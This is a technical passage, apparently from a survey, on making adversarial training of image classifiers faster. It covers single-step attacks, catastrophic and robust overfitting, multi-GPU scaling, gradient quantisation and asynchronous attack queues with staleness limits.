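The learning rate drops by a further factor of ten in the second and third phases, so the slow epochs on large images mainly make small adjustments to the model. Fifteen epochs at the speed of the third phase would take 24 hours, about twice the actual 12.1 hours.

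Progressive resizing, however, explains little of the advantage over free training. A pass in the second phase takes about as long as a pass of the free run, which kept one image size throughout. If all 15 epochs ran at that speed, the total would be 13.3 hours, so the faster first phase and slower third phase together save only 1.2 hours. FGSM is faster mainly because it makes 30 passes over the data, while free training makes 92. That ratio of 3.1 accounts for almost all of the 3.2-fold speedup when both use mixed precision.

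The shorter FGSM run produced about the same robustness as free training but lower accuracy on unaltered images. With a perturbation limit of 2/255, FGSM training reached 43.4% robust accuracy and 60.9% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 43.3% and 64.4% for free training. At 4/255, FGSM training was about one point lower in robust accuracy and five points lower on unaltered images.

The recipe also does not suit every method. When Wong and colleagues applied the same three phases to free training at 4/255, using as much computation as FGSM, its robust accuracy fell from 31.1% to 27.8% at best. They had not tuned the recipe for free training and suspected that free training needed more epochs, as it had on CIFAR-10.

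### Catastrophic overfitting

Schedule length also affects whether single-step training ends in catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one such collapse in a CIFAR-10 model trained with FGSM and no random start. Around epoch 23 of 30, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so tracking only FGSM accuracy would have hidden the collapse.

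FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear within the perturbation limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + r, y)\big)\Big]$$

where r is a random shift within the limit. A value of 1 means that the gradient points the same way at both places, and a value near 0 means that the two directions are unrelated. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The network had become so curved around each image that one step no longer found a damaging change, and the model could lower its training loss without resisting real attacks.

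A random start helps, but researchers disagreed about why. Wong and colleagues thought it exposed the model to more varied perturbations, since plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by pushing every pixel of the PGD perturbations to the full limit before training on them. The model reached 50.6% robust accuracy, about the same as with ordinary PGD, so variety wasn't essential. They proposed that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter on average, which keeps it where the linear approximation holds. At a limit of 8/255, the recommended random start and step size produce an average change equivalent to about 7/255 per pixel. When both methods used early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did almost as well as FGSM with a random start (45.35% compared with 45.60%).

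By this account, a random start only postpones the problem to larger perturbations. In 30-epoch experiments on CIFAR-10, it raised the largest workable perturbation limit from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. On ImageNet, however, plain FGSM trained without collapsing under the three-phase recipe at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, while FGSM with a random start collapsed at 6/255 after about three epochs. The ImageNet results come from single runs, so they may be partly due to chance.

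Longer training gives catastrophic overfitting more time to occur. Rice and colleagues used the random start and attack step size of 10/255 that had worked in 30 epochs with a cyclic schedule. Over 200 epochs with a stepwise schedule, the same attack led to catastrophic overfitting, and they had to cut the step size to 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a cyclic schedule can act as early stopping, ending the run before the model learns to exploit the weak attack. Their experiments don't separate the effects of epoch count and learning rate. But length alone does not cause the failure, because training with the smaller step size avoided it for 200 epochs.

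A check that takes little compute can catch most collapses. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stopped training if accuracy under the attack suddenly dropped. With this check, a run with no random start ended with 38.9% robust accuracy instead of zero. However, its accuracy on unaltered images was only 71%, compared with about 85% for a successful run.

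Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse, even in runs of 200 epochs, by adding a penalty for low gradient alignment called GradAlign, but it made FGSM training about three times as slow. At 8/255 the extra time isn't worthwhile, since GradAlign reached 47.6% and PGD-2, which needs only three passes per batch, reached 48.4%. At 16/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed to zero and PGD-2 averaged 9.9%, with large differences between runs. GradAlign reached 28.9% and PGD-10 reached 33.2%.

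Researchers have since proposed many other remedies, which *SORA* (2026) groups by approach, including added randomness, regularisation and step sizes that adapt during training. They still disagree about the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response in a model, and attributes it to the narrow range of directions that a single-step attack explores. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) attributes it to weight drift.

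### The slower loss of robustness in long runs

The decline that Rice and colleagues saw after epoch 100 is a different problem, which they call robust overfitting. It is gradual and affects PGD training too. The model keeps improving against the training attack on images it has seen but gets worse against the same attack on new ones. After a catastrophic collapse, by contrast, a stronger attack succeeds even on the training images. The two problems may still share a mechanism. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that models lose features shared between classes gradually during robust overfitting and almost completely in a catastrophic collapse.

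A short cyclic schedule can avoid the decline by ending near the peak. Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM for 200 epochs on the step-by-step schedule, and robust accuracy peaked at 46.3% but finished at 40.2%. A cyclic run of 50 epochs finished at 46.8%, matching the peak in a quarter of the time without the need to save and test intermediate models. However, too few epochs leave the model undertrained, and too many bring the decline back. Extending a cyclic PGD run from 200 to 300 epochs made both the best and the final model worse.

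The longer schedule still produces a more robust model if training stops at the right time. Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules with PGD training, including a 200-epoch cyclic one, but none matched the peak robust accuracy reached just after a sudden drop in the learning rate. With a ResNet-18, that peak was 53.3%, compared with 50.7% for Wong and colleagues' 40-epoch cyclic run. The true gap is probably smaller than 2.6 points, because Rice and colleagues tested with a weaker attack and used the test images to choose the best epoch.

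### Larger batches leave too few updates

A short schedule and a large batch both reduce the number of weight updates, and together they can leave too few. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a cyclic schedule at several batch sizes, and found that large batches gave much worse results than small ones. They explain that the schedule needs a certain number of updates to complete its cycle properly, and a larger batch allows fewer updates in the same number of epochs.

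The 15-epoch FGSM run above makes 5,865 updates at a batch size of 128, but would make only 375 at 2,048. The learning rate would have to reach its peak in fewer than 200 updates, increasing 16 times as much at each one. A peak chosen for small batches may also be wrong for large ones, so the number of updates may not be the whole explanation.

For their large-batch FGSM runs, Zhang, Lu and colleagues went back to a step schedule with early stopping. On ImageNet they trained for 30 epochs, cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 20, 25 and 28, and used a learning-rate rule designed for large batches. A lab that moves from one GPU to many may therefore not keep the full saving from a short cyclic schedule.

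### Fast methods under equal conditions

Training methods are hard to compare across papers because the networks, schedules and data often differ too. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) removed many of these differences by reimplementing over twenty methods in one codebase. On CIFAR-10, they used each method to train a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with a one-cycle learning rate, a batch size of 128 and no extra data. They ran each method three times and, from each run, kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. The table shows selected results, with the standard deviation across runs.

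| Method | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 |
| "Free" training | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 |

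The speedups are modest when the network and number of epochs are fixed. LIET, which removes information about the labels to prevent collapse, is 2.7 times as fast as PGD with weight averaging and loses half a point. FGSM-RS-CS, which makes training converge more smoothly, is 3.9 times as fast and loses nearly two points.

The choice of PGD baseline matters more than the choice between the best fast methods. Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights from training as the final model, added six points to PGD for about 1% more time. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, which is clearly true of PGD without averaging. With averaging, PGD remained slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, LIET scored 19.88% and PGD 19.77%. That difference is within the variation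 between runs, and LIET took 40% of the time PGD did.

FGSM with a random start did no better in 100 epochs than in 30. Its average of 43.09% is almost the same as the 43.21% that Wong and colleagues' model scored under AutoAttack, though the two setups differ in other ways. Results varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of more than five points, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will work.

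ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to stay linear near each image, varied even more. It averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which is consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under PGD-10, the attack used to choose the best epoch, it averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of only 3.46 points, so the failed run must have looked fairly robust to that attack. A quick PGD check during training can miss this kind of failure, so the final model still needs a test with AutoAttack.

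Some methods also save time by using more memory. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from information saved earlier in training and needed 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for PGD with weight averaging. LIET needed only 4.6 GB and was slightly more robust, so it is the better choice for a lab with small GPUs.

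## What is gained by spreading the work over many GPUs?

Adding GPUs shortens training by dividing the work among them, whereas half-precision arithmetic and short schedules reduce the work itself. On ImageNet, Zhang, Lu and colleagues cut a 30-epoch PGD run from about 50 hours on 6 GPUs to 16 hours on 36. The faster run used nearly twice as many GPU-hours because the GPUs spent almost half of each epoch exchanging gradients over a slow network. How much time extra GPUs save depends mainly on how long this exchange takes compared with generating the attack.

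### One data-parallel step

Suppose M GPUs each hold the same copy of the weights θ. One weight update then goes as follows:

1. Each GPU draws its own B training examples.
2. Each GPU runs K attack passes on its examples. This needs no communication, because each image is a separate problem.
3. Each GPU makes one update pass on its attacked examples, which gives it a weight gradient averaged over its own share.
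4. The GPUs exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every GPU applies the same update, so the copies of the model stay identical.

In symbols, with η as the learning rate and δ as the perturbation that the attack found for each example:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t,\; x_{ij}+\delta_{ij},\; y_{ij})$$

*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) points out that this is the same update a single device would make with a batch of MB examples. In practice, batch normalisation makes the two updates differ slightly, because most software computes its statistics separately on each GPU.

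Workers commonly carry out step 4 in one of two ways. With a parameter server, every worker sends its gradient to one machine, which averages the gradients and sends the result back. With ring all-reduce, each machine cuts its gradient into pieces, and the machines pass the pieces around a ring, adding their own values as they go, then circulate the finished sums. Each machine in the ring sends less than twice the size of the gradient, however many machines take part. A parameter server has to receive and send a full gradient for every worker, so its network link can become a bottleneck.

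### Why longer attacks scale better

The GPUs exchange gradients once per update, whether the attack took one step or thirty. The amount of data depends on the number of weights in training, and the attack length doesn't affect it. Let t_c be the time for one exchange. If training moves from one machine to M machines and each keeps the same number of examples per update, an epoch needs M times fewer updates, and the speedup is

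$$\text{speedup} = M \times \frac{K\,t_{\text{attack}} + t_{\text{update}}}{K\,t_{\text{attack}} + t_{\text{update}} + t_c}$$

As the number of attack steps K grows, computation takes much longer than communication (t_c), and the speedup approaches the number of GPUs, M. When the attack is short and the network connecting the GPUs is slow, communication takes most of the time and most of the added GPU capacity goes unused.

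Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, provide a fairly direct test. They trained a ResNet-50 for 150 epochs on either 2 or 8 V100 GPUs, with two GPUs in each machine. The total batch stayed at 256, so both runs made the same number of updates and the only change was how many images each GPU handled. The ideal speedup would be 4. These are their times for CIFAR-10:

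| Training | 2 GPUs (hours) | 8 GPUs (hours) | Speedup | Increase in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 133% |
| One attack step | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 52% |
| PGD-7 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 32% |

The speedup rises with the number of attack steps, as the formula predicts. Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, has larger images, and each pass takes longer. Standard training on this dataset sped up by a factor of 2.1, and training with a one-step attack by a factor of 3.1.

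With the total batch fixed, going from 2 GPUs to 8 cut each GPU's share from 128 images to 32. But Goodwin and colleagues found that shrinking the batch on a GPU saves less and less time per attack, so beyond some point a lab can use more GPUs efficiently only by making the total batch larger.

### The first large runs

Google researchers used many machines for adversarial training before anyone had made training on multi-step attacks work on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on 50 machines with 32 images each, for a total batch of 1,600. They altered half the images in each batch with a one-step attack and made about 150,000 updates. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, the model classified 73.9% of images correctly under a one-step attack but only 1.5% under a multi-step one. They also tried training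 on multi-step attacks, which took much more computation and brought no benefit.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) extended PGD training to ImageNet two years later, again with a batch of 1,600. It used 53 workers, of which 50 contributed gradients to each update and three served as backups. Backups help because a synchronised update otherwise has to wait for the slowest machine.

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known early run. The team used PGD with 30 steps, which they estimated multiplies the computation needed for training by about 30. They spread the work over 128 V100 GPUs with 32 images each, for a total batch of 4,096. Training for 110 epochs took about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for a ResNet-152, or roughly 4,900 and 6,700 GPU-hours. The ResNet-101 reached 49.7% accuracy under a ten-step attack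 with a limit of 16/255, where the best earlier result, on a different network, was 27.9%. The attack tried to make the model give a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error.

With a batch of 4,096, an epoch takes about 313 updates, so the ResNet-152 run made about 34,400 updates at 5.4 seconds each. Thirty of the 31 passes in each update needed no communication, which Zhang, Lu and colleagues give as the reason communication took a small share of that run's time.

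The same training code made it practical to compare whole ImageNet runs. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a ResNet-152 on a mixture of original and attacked images, and it reached 20.9% accuracy under a 2,000-step attack. Training on attacked images alone raised this to 39.2%. They attributed the difference to batch normalisation, which computes one set of statistics for two very different kinds of image when a batch contains both. Kurakin and colleagues had mixed the two kinds in every batch, which may partly explain why multi-step attacks did not help them.

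Other groups soon needed similar amounts of hardware. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), which chooses a separate perturbation limit for each image, also trained with PGD-30 and generated the attacks in FP16. A ResNet-50 took 92 hours on 64 V100s, and a ResNet-152 took 94 hours on 128, or about 12,000 GPU-hours. Choosing the limits requires an additional attack, which probably explains much of why training took longer than the 52 hours Xie and colleagues needed. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) instead reduced the computation by adding a penalty that keeps the loss nearly linear around each image. On 128 Google TPU v3 cores, this was five times as fast as adversarial training.

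### Six GPUs compared with 36

Few labs have 128 GPUs or a network built to connect them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested a more modest setup of up to six machines with six GPUs each, connected by 1-gigabit-per-second ethernet. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 30 epochs with four-step PGD or with FGSM. The batch size was 512 on one machine and 3,072 across six. They also measured communication on a cluster with much faster links, using NVLink within each machine and InfiniBand between machines.

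| Run | GPUs | Computation per epoch (s) | Communication per epoch (s) | Hours for 30 epochs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one machine | 6 | 6,022 | – | 50.2 | 301 |
| PGD, ethernet | 36 | 1,062 | 898 | 16.3 | 588 |
| PGD, fast network | 36 | 1,062 | 15 | 9.0 | 323 |
| FGSM, one machine | 6 | 1,544 | – | 12.9 | 77 |
| FGSM, ethernet | 36 | 250 | 859 | 9.2 | 333 |
| FGSM, fast network | 36 | 250 | 15 | 2.2 | 80 |

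The totals for the fast network are estimates, which combine its measured 15 seconds of communication with the computation times from the ethernet runs.

Over ethernet, six times as many GPUs made PGD training 3.1 times as fast and FGSM training only 1.4 times as fast. Computation scaled almost perfectly, by a factor of 5.7 for PGD and 6.2 for FGSM, but communication limited the overall speedup, taking 46% of each PGD epoch and 77% of each FGSM epoch. For FGSM, the extra 30 GPUs shortened the run by less than four hours and used another 256 GPU-hours. With the fast network, the same GPUs would finish the FGSM run in just over two hours for almost no extra GPU-hours.

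The two methods spent nearly the same time on communication, as expected if the attack adds none. The times were identical in two further experiments on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, run on 12 machines with one GPU each. Communication took 86 seconds per epoch with a ResNet-18 and 302 seconds with a larger WideResNet, whether the attack was ten-step PGD or FGSM.

On ImageNet, attack length may not fully explain the gap between PGD and FGSM. Four-step PGD makes five passes per batch and FGSM makes two, so PGD should take about 2.5 times as much computation. On one machine it took 3.9 times as much, which suggests that the two programs differed in other ways. The effect of the network is still clear. If each PGD pass takes a fifth of the 1,062 seconds, a 30-step attack would need about 6,600 seconds of computation per epoch, and six machines would be about 5.3 times as fast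 as one, even over ethernet.

The size of the network explains most of the communication time. A ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so its gradient takes up 102 megabytes at 32 bits per weight. In a ring of six machines, each sends about 170 megabytes per update, which takes at least 1.4 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. Over the 417 updates in an epoch, that comes to about 570 seconds. The rest of the measured 898 seconds is probably overhead.

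The slow network also made the larger batch necessary. At a batch size of 512, an epoch has about 2,500 updates, and exchanging gradients at the measured 2.15 seconds each would take 5,400 seconds. With computation added, the epoch would take longer than the 6,022 seconds it takes on one machine. On such a network, 36 GPUs save time only if they make fewer, larger updates. Enlarging the batch lowered accuracy until Zhang, Lu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate separately for each layer.

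Using an attack that needs less computation can also be a better choice than adding GPUs. FGSM on one machine finished in 12.9 hours and reached 37.18% accuracy under AutoAttack, while PGD on 36 GPUs took 16.3 hours over ethernet and reached 36.04%. PGD was more accurate on unaltered images, at 63.75% compared with 58.99%. A lab that cares mainly about robust accuracy would gain nothing from the larger PGD run, though FGSM risks catastrophic overfitting.

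Extra GPUs can also make more demanding methods practical, such as adversarial training for randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, which allows a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Adversarial training for such a classifier attacks several noisy copies of every training image. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used distributed training to attack 20 copies per image, compared with 2 in their baseline. With ten times as many copies, the share of images with both a correct answer and a guarantee rose by only 2.2 points at most, from 76.2% to 78.4%.

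### Sending fewer bits

When the network is the bottleneck, the GPUs can send a rougher version of the gradient. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used a randomised quantiser with b bits, which divides the range from zero to the length of the whole gradient, ‖g‖, into s = 2ᵇ equal levels. Each component g_i then moves to one of the two nearest levels at random, with the nearer level more likely:

$$Q(g_i) = \|g\|_2\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \in \Big\{\frac{l}{s},\, \frac{l+1}{s}\Big\}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\xi_i] = \frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_2}$$

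Here l/s is the level just below the component's true relative size. A value three-tenths of the way between two levels is rounded up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7, so the rounded gradient is correct on average, but any single rounded gradient can be far off. In a network of 25.6 million weights, a typical component is about 1/5,000 of the gradient's length. If the quantiser treats the whole gradient at once, 8 bits give levels 1/256 apart, so a typical component is rounded to zero about 95% of the time and otherwise to about 20 times its true size. With 16 bits, the same component is about 13 times the spacing between levels, so the rounding error is at most about 8%.

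The table shows the effect on the ImageNet runs, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-10. In the last row, the program rounded the gradient twice, once on the way to a central server and again on the way back.

| Bits | PGD: unaltered | PGD: robust | PGD: communication (s) | FGSM: unaltered | FGSM: robust | FGSM: communication (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 63.75% | 38.45% | 898 | 58.02% | 40.27% | 859 |
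| 16 | 61.77% | 38.40% | 850 | 54.71% | 39.29% | 849 |
| 8 | 56.53% | 37.90% | 592 | 50.11% | 36.38% | 594 |
| 8, both directions | 53.09% | 34.59% | 1,091 | 48.27% | 33.20% | 1,013 |

The paper emphasises that 8-bit PGD training loses only 0.55 points of robust accuracy, but it also loses 7.2 points of accuracy on unaltered images and shortens the whole epoch by only about 16%. FGSM shortens its epoch by 24% and loses 7.9 points on unaltered images and 3.9 points of robust accuracy. The 16-bit version saves almost no time and still loses two to three points on unaltered images. With 32-bit gradients, the fast network removed 98% of the communication time without lowering robust accuracy.

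Halving the number of bits did not halve the communication time as expected, perhaps because each machine sent its whole quantised gradient to every other machine. Machines in a ring can add 32-bit gradients together as they pass them on, but they would have to round quantised gradients again at every step. The reported volume of 1,462 megabytes per update at 16 bits fits this explanation, because it equals 30 copies of the gradient, one from each of six machines to each of the other five. At 1 gigabit per second, that exchange would take about 850 seconds per epoch, which matches the measured time.

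The paper also lists 30 copies for the 32-bit runs, but sending that much would take about 1,700 seconds per epoch, nearly twice the measured time. Those runs presumably added the gradients along the way and sent less. Rounding in both directions cut the total volume to 244 megabytes but took the longest, probably because all the data had to pass through one server's link.

### What the convergence theorem covers

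Zhang, Lu and colleagues also prove that their method converges, in the sense that the gradient of the min-max objective becomes small on average. Let A be the expected squared length of that gradient, averaged over T updates. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, their theorem states that, for some constant C,

$$A \;\le\; C\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{MB}} + q + e\Big), \qquad q = \min\big(\sqrt{d}\,/\,2^b,\;\; d\,/\,4^b\big)$$

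- The term 1/√T shrinks as training continues. It is the usual rate for ordinary training, so the attack does not worsen it.
- The term σ/√(MB) comes from estimating the gradient on a random batch. σ measures how much the gradient varies between examples, M is the number of workers and B is the smallest batch on any of them.
- The term q comes from quantisation, where d is the number of weights and b the number of bits. For a ResNet-50, it is about 3,300 times larger at 8 bits than at 16.
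- The last term, e, measures how far the attack falls short of the worst perturbation. More GPUs do nothing to reduce it.

More updates shrink only the first term. With the number of epochs fixed, moving from one machine to six divides T by six and multiplies the total batch by six. The first term then grows by a factor of about 2.4 while the second shrinks by the same factor, so the theorem does not guarantee that a larger batch helps overall.

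The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation. As the change to an image varies, the loss then forms a dome with a single peak, so an attack that keeps climbing will reach the worst case. The loss of a deep network generally doesn't have this shape. The paper notes that adding a suitable penalty on the perturbation could create it, and says that the analysis needs the assumption to be tractable. Cao and colleagues make the weaker assumption that each image has only one worst perturbation, but real networks can violate that too.

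The theorem also gives no guarantee for the runs in the tables, though it shows which sources of error matter. The layerwise learning rate keeps a scaling factor between a lower and an upper constant, and the full bound contains the upper constant divided by the lower one. The experiments set the lower constant to zero, which makes the bound infinite. Even a small training gradient does not ensure high robust accuracy on new images.

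### Training on newer hardware

Recent papers report adversarial training on anything from one GPU to a large cluster. At the upper end, *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of CLIP from scratch on web images in about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod. Training began with 5.12 billion samples at 112 pixels and PGD-2, then used far fewer samples at 224 pixels with PGD-3 and at 336 pixels with PGD-4. Almost 90% of the samples therefore used the smallest images and the fewest attack steps.

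Wang and colleagues then trained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on 32 A5000 GPUs for about a day and a half, or roughly 1,150 GPU-hours. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small additional matrices. This reduces communication as well as computation, because the GPUs need to exchange gradients only for the weights being trained.

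Many other projects fit on a single machine, so they avoid the slow links between machines. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) used four H100 GPUs to make a 20-billion-parameter model for images and text more robust. The model's large internal representations and the wish to finish quickly limited training to six images per GPU and two attack steps. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also used at most four GPUs per run. Its most demanding adversarial training runs took 9 to 40 hours, depending on the model.

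Attack passes need no communication only when each GPU can hold a full copy of the model. For larger models, software such as DeepSpeed's ZeRO-3 splits the weights among the GPUs. Each GPU must then collect the missing weights during every pass, including the attack passes, so communication grows with K. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used ZeRO-3 on eight A100s. Based on operation counts, one attack step was expected to increase training time by about 66%, but the measured increase was much smaller, at 2.5 hours for a 13-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes the smaller increase to a design in which the attack needs only forward passes through a frozen language model.

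These papers each report the time for only one hardware setup, so they don't show how much faster additional GPUs made training. Faster GPUs don't solve the communication problem, because they shorten the attack but not the exchange of data between GPUs. If the GPUs in the ethernet experiment had been five times as fast, a PGD epoch would have taken about 1,110 seconds instead of 1,960, and communication would have taken up 81% of that time.

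Devices also do not have to average across the whole group at every update. In the decentralised methods that Cao and colleagues study, each device attacks its examples using its own slightly different copy of the model and averages weights only with its neighbours. In their large-batch simulations, these methods gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the standard data-parallel method with plain gradient descent.

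## Can attacks be generated while the model is being updated?

Data parallelism shortens attacks and weight updates but still runs them one after the other. The two jobs can run at the same time if the attack uses slightly old weights. On MNIST, Bhat and colleagues used eight GPUs this way to train about five times as fast as on one, with no loss of robustness. In their tests, robust accuracy stayed near 90% when attacks used weights 32 updates old, but fell to about 5% at 64 updates.

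### The queue

The system of Bhat and colleagues has one trainer GPU and up to seven worker GPUs:

1. Each worker takes a batch of 128 images and runs the whole attack on it, using its copy of the weights.
2. The worker puts the finished batch in a queue in shared memory and starts on another.
3. The trainer takes a batch from the queue, makes one update pass and changes the weights.
4. Every 100 updates, the trainer saves the current weights for the workers to use.

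Suppose two workers each generate a batch of adversarial examples from the same weights and finish together. The trainer updates the model on the first batch, so the second batch is one update old when the trainer reaches it. An example's staleness is the number of updates between generating it and training on it. A stale example targets a weakness that the model may no longer have. Capping the queue's size limits staleness, because workers wait when the queue is full.

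Workers send the trainer images instead of gradients, which can greatly reduce traffic. A batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images takes 1.6 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, while the gradient of WideResNet-34-10 takes about 184 megabytes. However, the workers also need new weights, which are as large as the gradient. Saving the weights only every 100 updates keeps this traffic low, but the workers then generate attacks using older weights.

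### Where staleness breaks training

Staleness varies from batch to batch on real hardware, so Bhat and colleagues studied it on a single GPU, where they could hold it constant. They filled a queue with s attacked batches. At every update they added a new batch and trained on the oldest, so each batch was exactly s updates old when the model trained on it. They tried values of s from 1 to 1,024, usually with 60,000 updates per run.

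Up to s = 32, the models kept about 90% robust accuracy and 98% accuracy on unaltered digits, the same as with fresh attacks. Beyond that, robust accuracy collapsed. An epoch has about 430 updates at this batch size, so s = 32 is about 7% of an epoch.

The model trained at s = 64 still did well on the stale examples it trained on, and failed only when the attack used its current weights. As in catastrophic overfitting, accuracy on the training attack does not reveal the failure, so a lab using a queue would also need to test the current model regularly with PGD.

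The eight-GPU run may have exceeded the simulated limit without harm. If the workers used only the saved weights, those weights were up to 100 updates old, and the attack and the queue added further delay. The final model still reached about 90%. One possible reason is that batches generated soon after each save were much fresher, and a mixture of ages may be safer than a constant delay of 64. Bhat and colleagues did not test this, so the threshold of 32 strictly applies only to constant staleness on MNIST.

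### Cycling

The attacked images suggest what goes wrong. With fresh attacks, the perturbations looked like random noise spread over the digit, but at s = 64 they formed a line segment that moved across the image and back over successive updates.

Bhat and colleagues explain this with a game of rock, paper, scissors in which one player's moves arrive late. Suppose the model starts to favour rock. The attacker answers with paper, but the paper takes several turns to reach the model, so the model keeps playing rock. When the paper arrives, the model switches to scissors. The attacker then switches to rock, but the queue is still full of paper, so the model favours scissors even more strongly. When the rocks arrive, it has to switch again, and the cycle repeats. Without the delay, the attacker would punish any strong preference at once, which would push the model towards a balanced mixture of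 moves.

Research on simpler games supports this explanation. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, analysed matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two players who adjust their strategies by a standard learning rule circle around the balanced solution and slowly spiral outwards. If both learn from payoffs that are m rounds old, the spiral grows at a rate proportional to

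$$m + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A single round of delay therefore makes it grow three times as fast. When the delay is m rounds, the players can cancel the effect by counting the latest payoff m + 1 extra times, as a prediction of the next one. But the proof that this works requires a learning rate smaller by a factor of (m + 1)(m + 2)/2, which is 3 for one round of delay and 561 for 32.

Delay looks more harmful in matching pennies than it was on MNIST, where a delay of 32 updates did no visible damage. In matching pennies, both players learn gradually from old information, while in adversarial training the attack starts afresh on each batch and only the model weights it uses are old.

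Other min-max problems are similarly sensitive to delays. Adibi, Mitra and Hassani (2023), in *Min-Max Optimization under Delays*, found that small delays made a leading algorithm diverge on simple problems it normally solves. They also proved that delayed methods still converge, though more slowly, when the loss is suitably convex in one player's variables and concave in the other's, but neural network losses generally have neither property.

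More training can sometimes end the cycling. Bhat and colleagues extended the failed s = 64 run from 60,000 to 300,000 updates. About halfway through, accuracy on fresh attacks suddenly rose to match accuracy on stale ones and stayed there, though they could not explain why. Five times as many updates would cancel the fivefold speedup, so a shorter queue is the better solution.

### How many workers one trainer can use

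Let a be the time one worker needs to attack a batch and u the time the trainer needs to update on it. A single GPU that alternates between the two jobs takes a + u per batch. With W workers, batches enter the queue at a rate of W/a, and the trainer can use at most 1/u of them per unit of time. The ideal speedup is therefore

$$\text{speedup} = (a + u)\,\min\!\left(\frac{W}{a},\, \frac{1}{u}\right)$$

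If every pass takes the same time, a K-step attack takes K times as long as the update (a = Ku), and this becomes

$$\text{speedup} = (K+1)\,\min\!\left(\frac{W}{K},\, 1\right)$$

K workers then keep one trainer fully busy. The K + 1 GPUs give a speedup of K + 1, so adversarial training takes no longer than standard training on one GPU. More workers only fill the queue. With fewer than K workers, the trainer is idle part of the time. With one worker and K = 8, the ideal speedup is only 1.1. Bhat and colleagues point out that the trainer could generate attacks while it waits.

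Their measured speedups for K = 8 fall short of the ideal:

| GPUs | Workers | Ideal speedup | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 6.8 | nearly 5 |
| 8 | 7 | 7.9 | just over 5 |
| 9 | 8 | 9.0 | not tested |

The curve flattened at about seven GPUs because the workers were producing batches faster than the trainer could use them. Bhat and colleagues consider this the expected saturation point, since an eight-step attack takes about eight times as long as an update. But at that ratio seven workers would not quite saturate the trainer, and the speedup would be close to eight.

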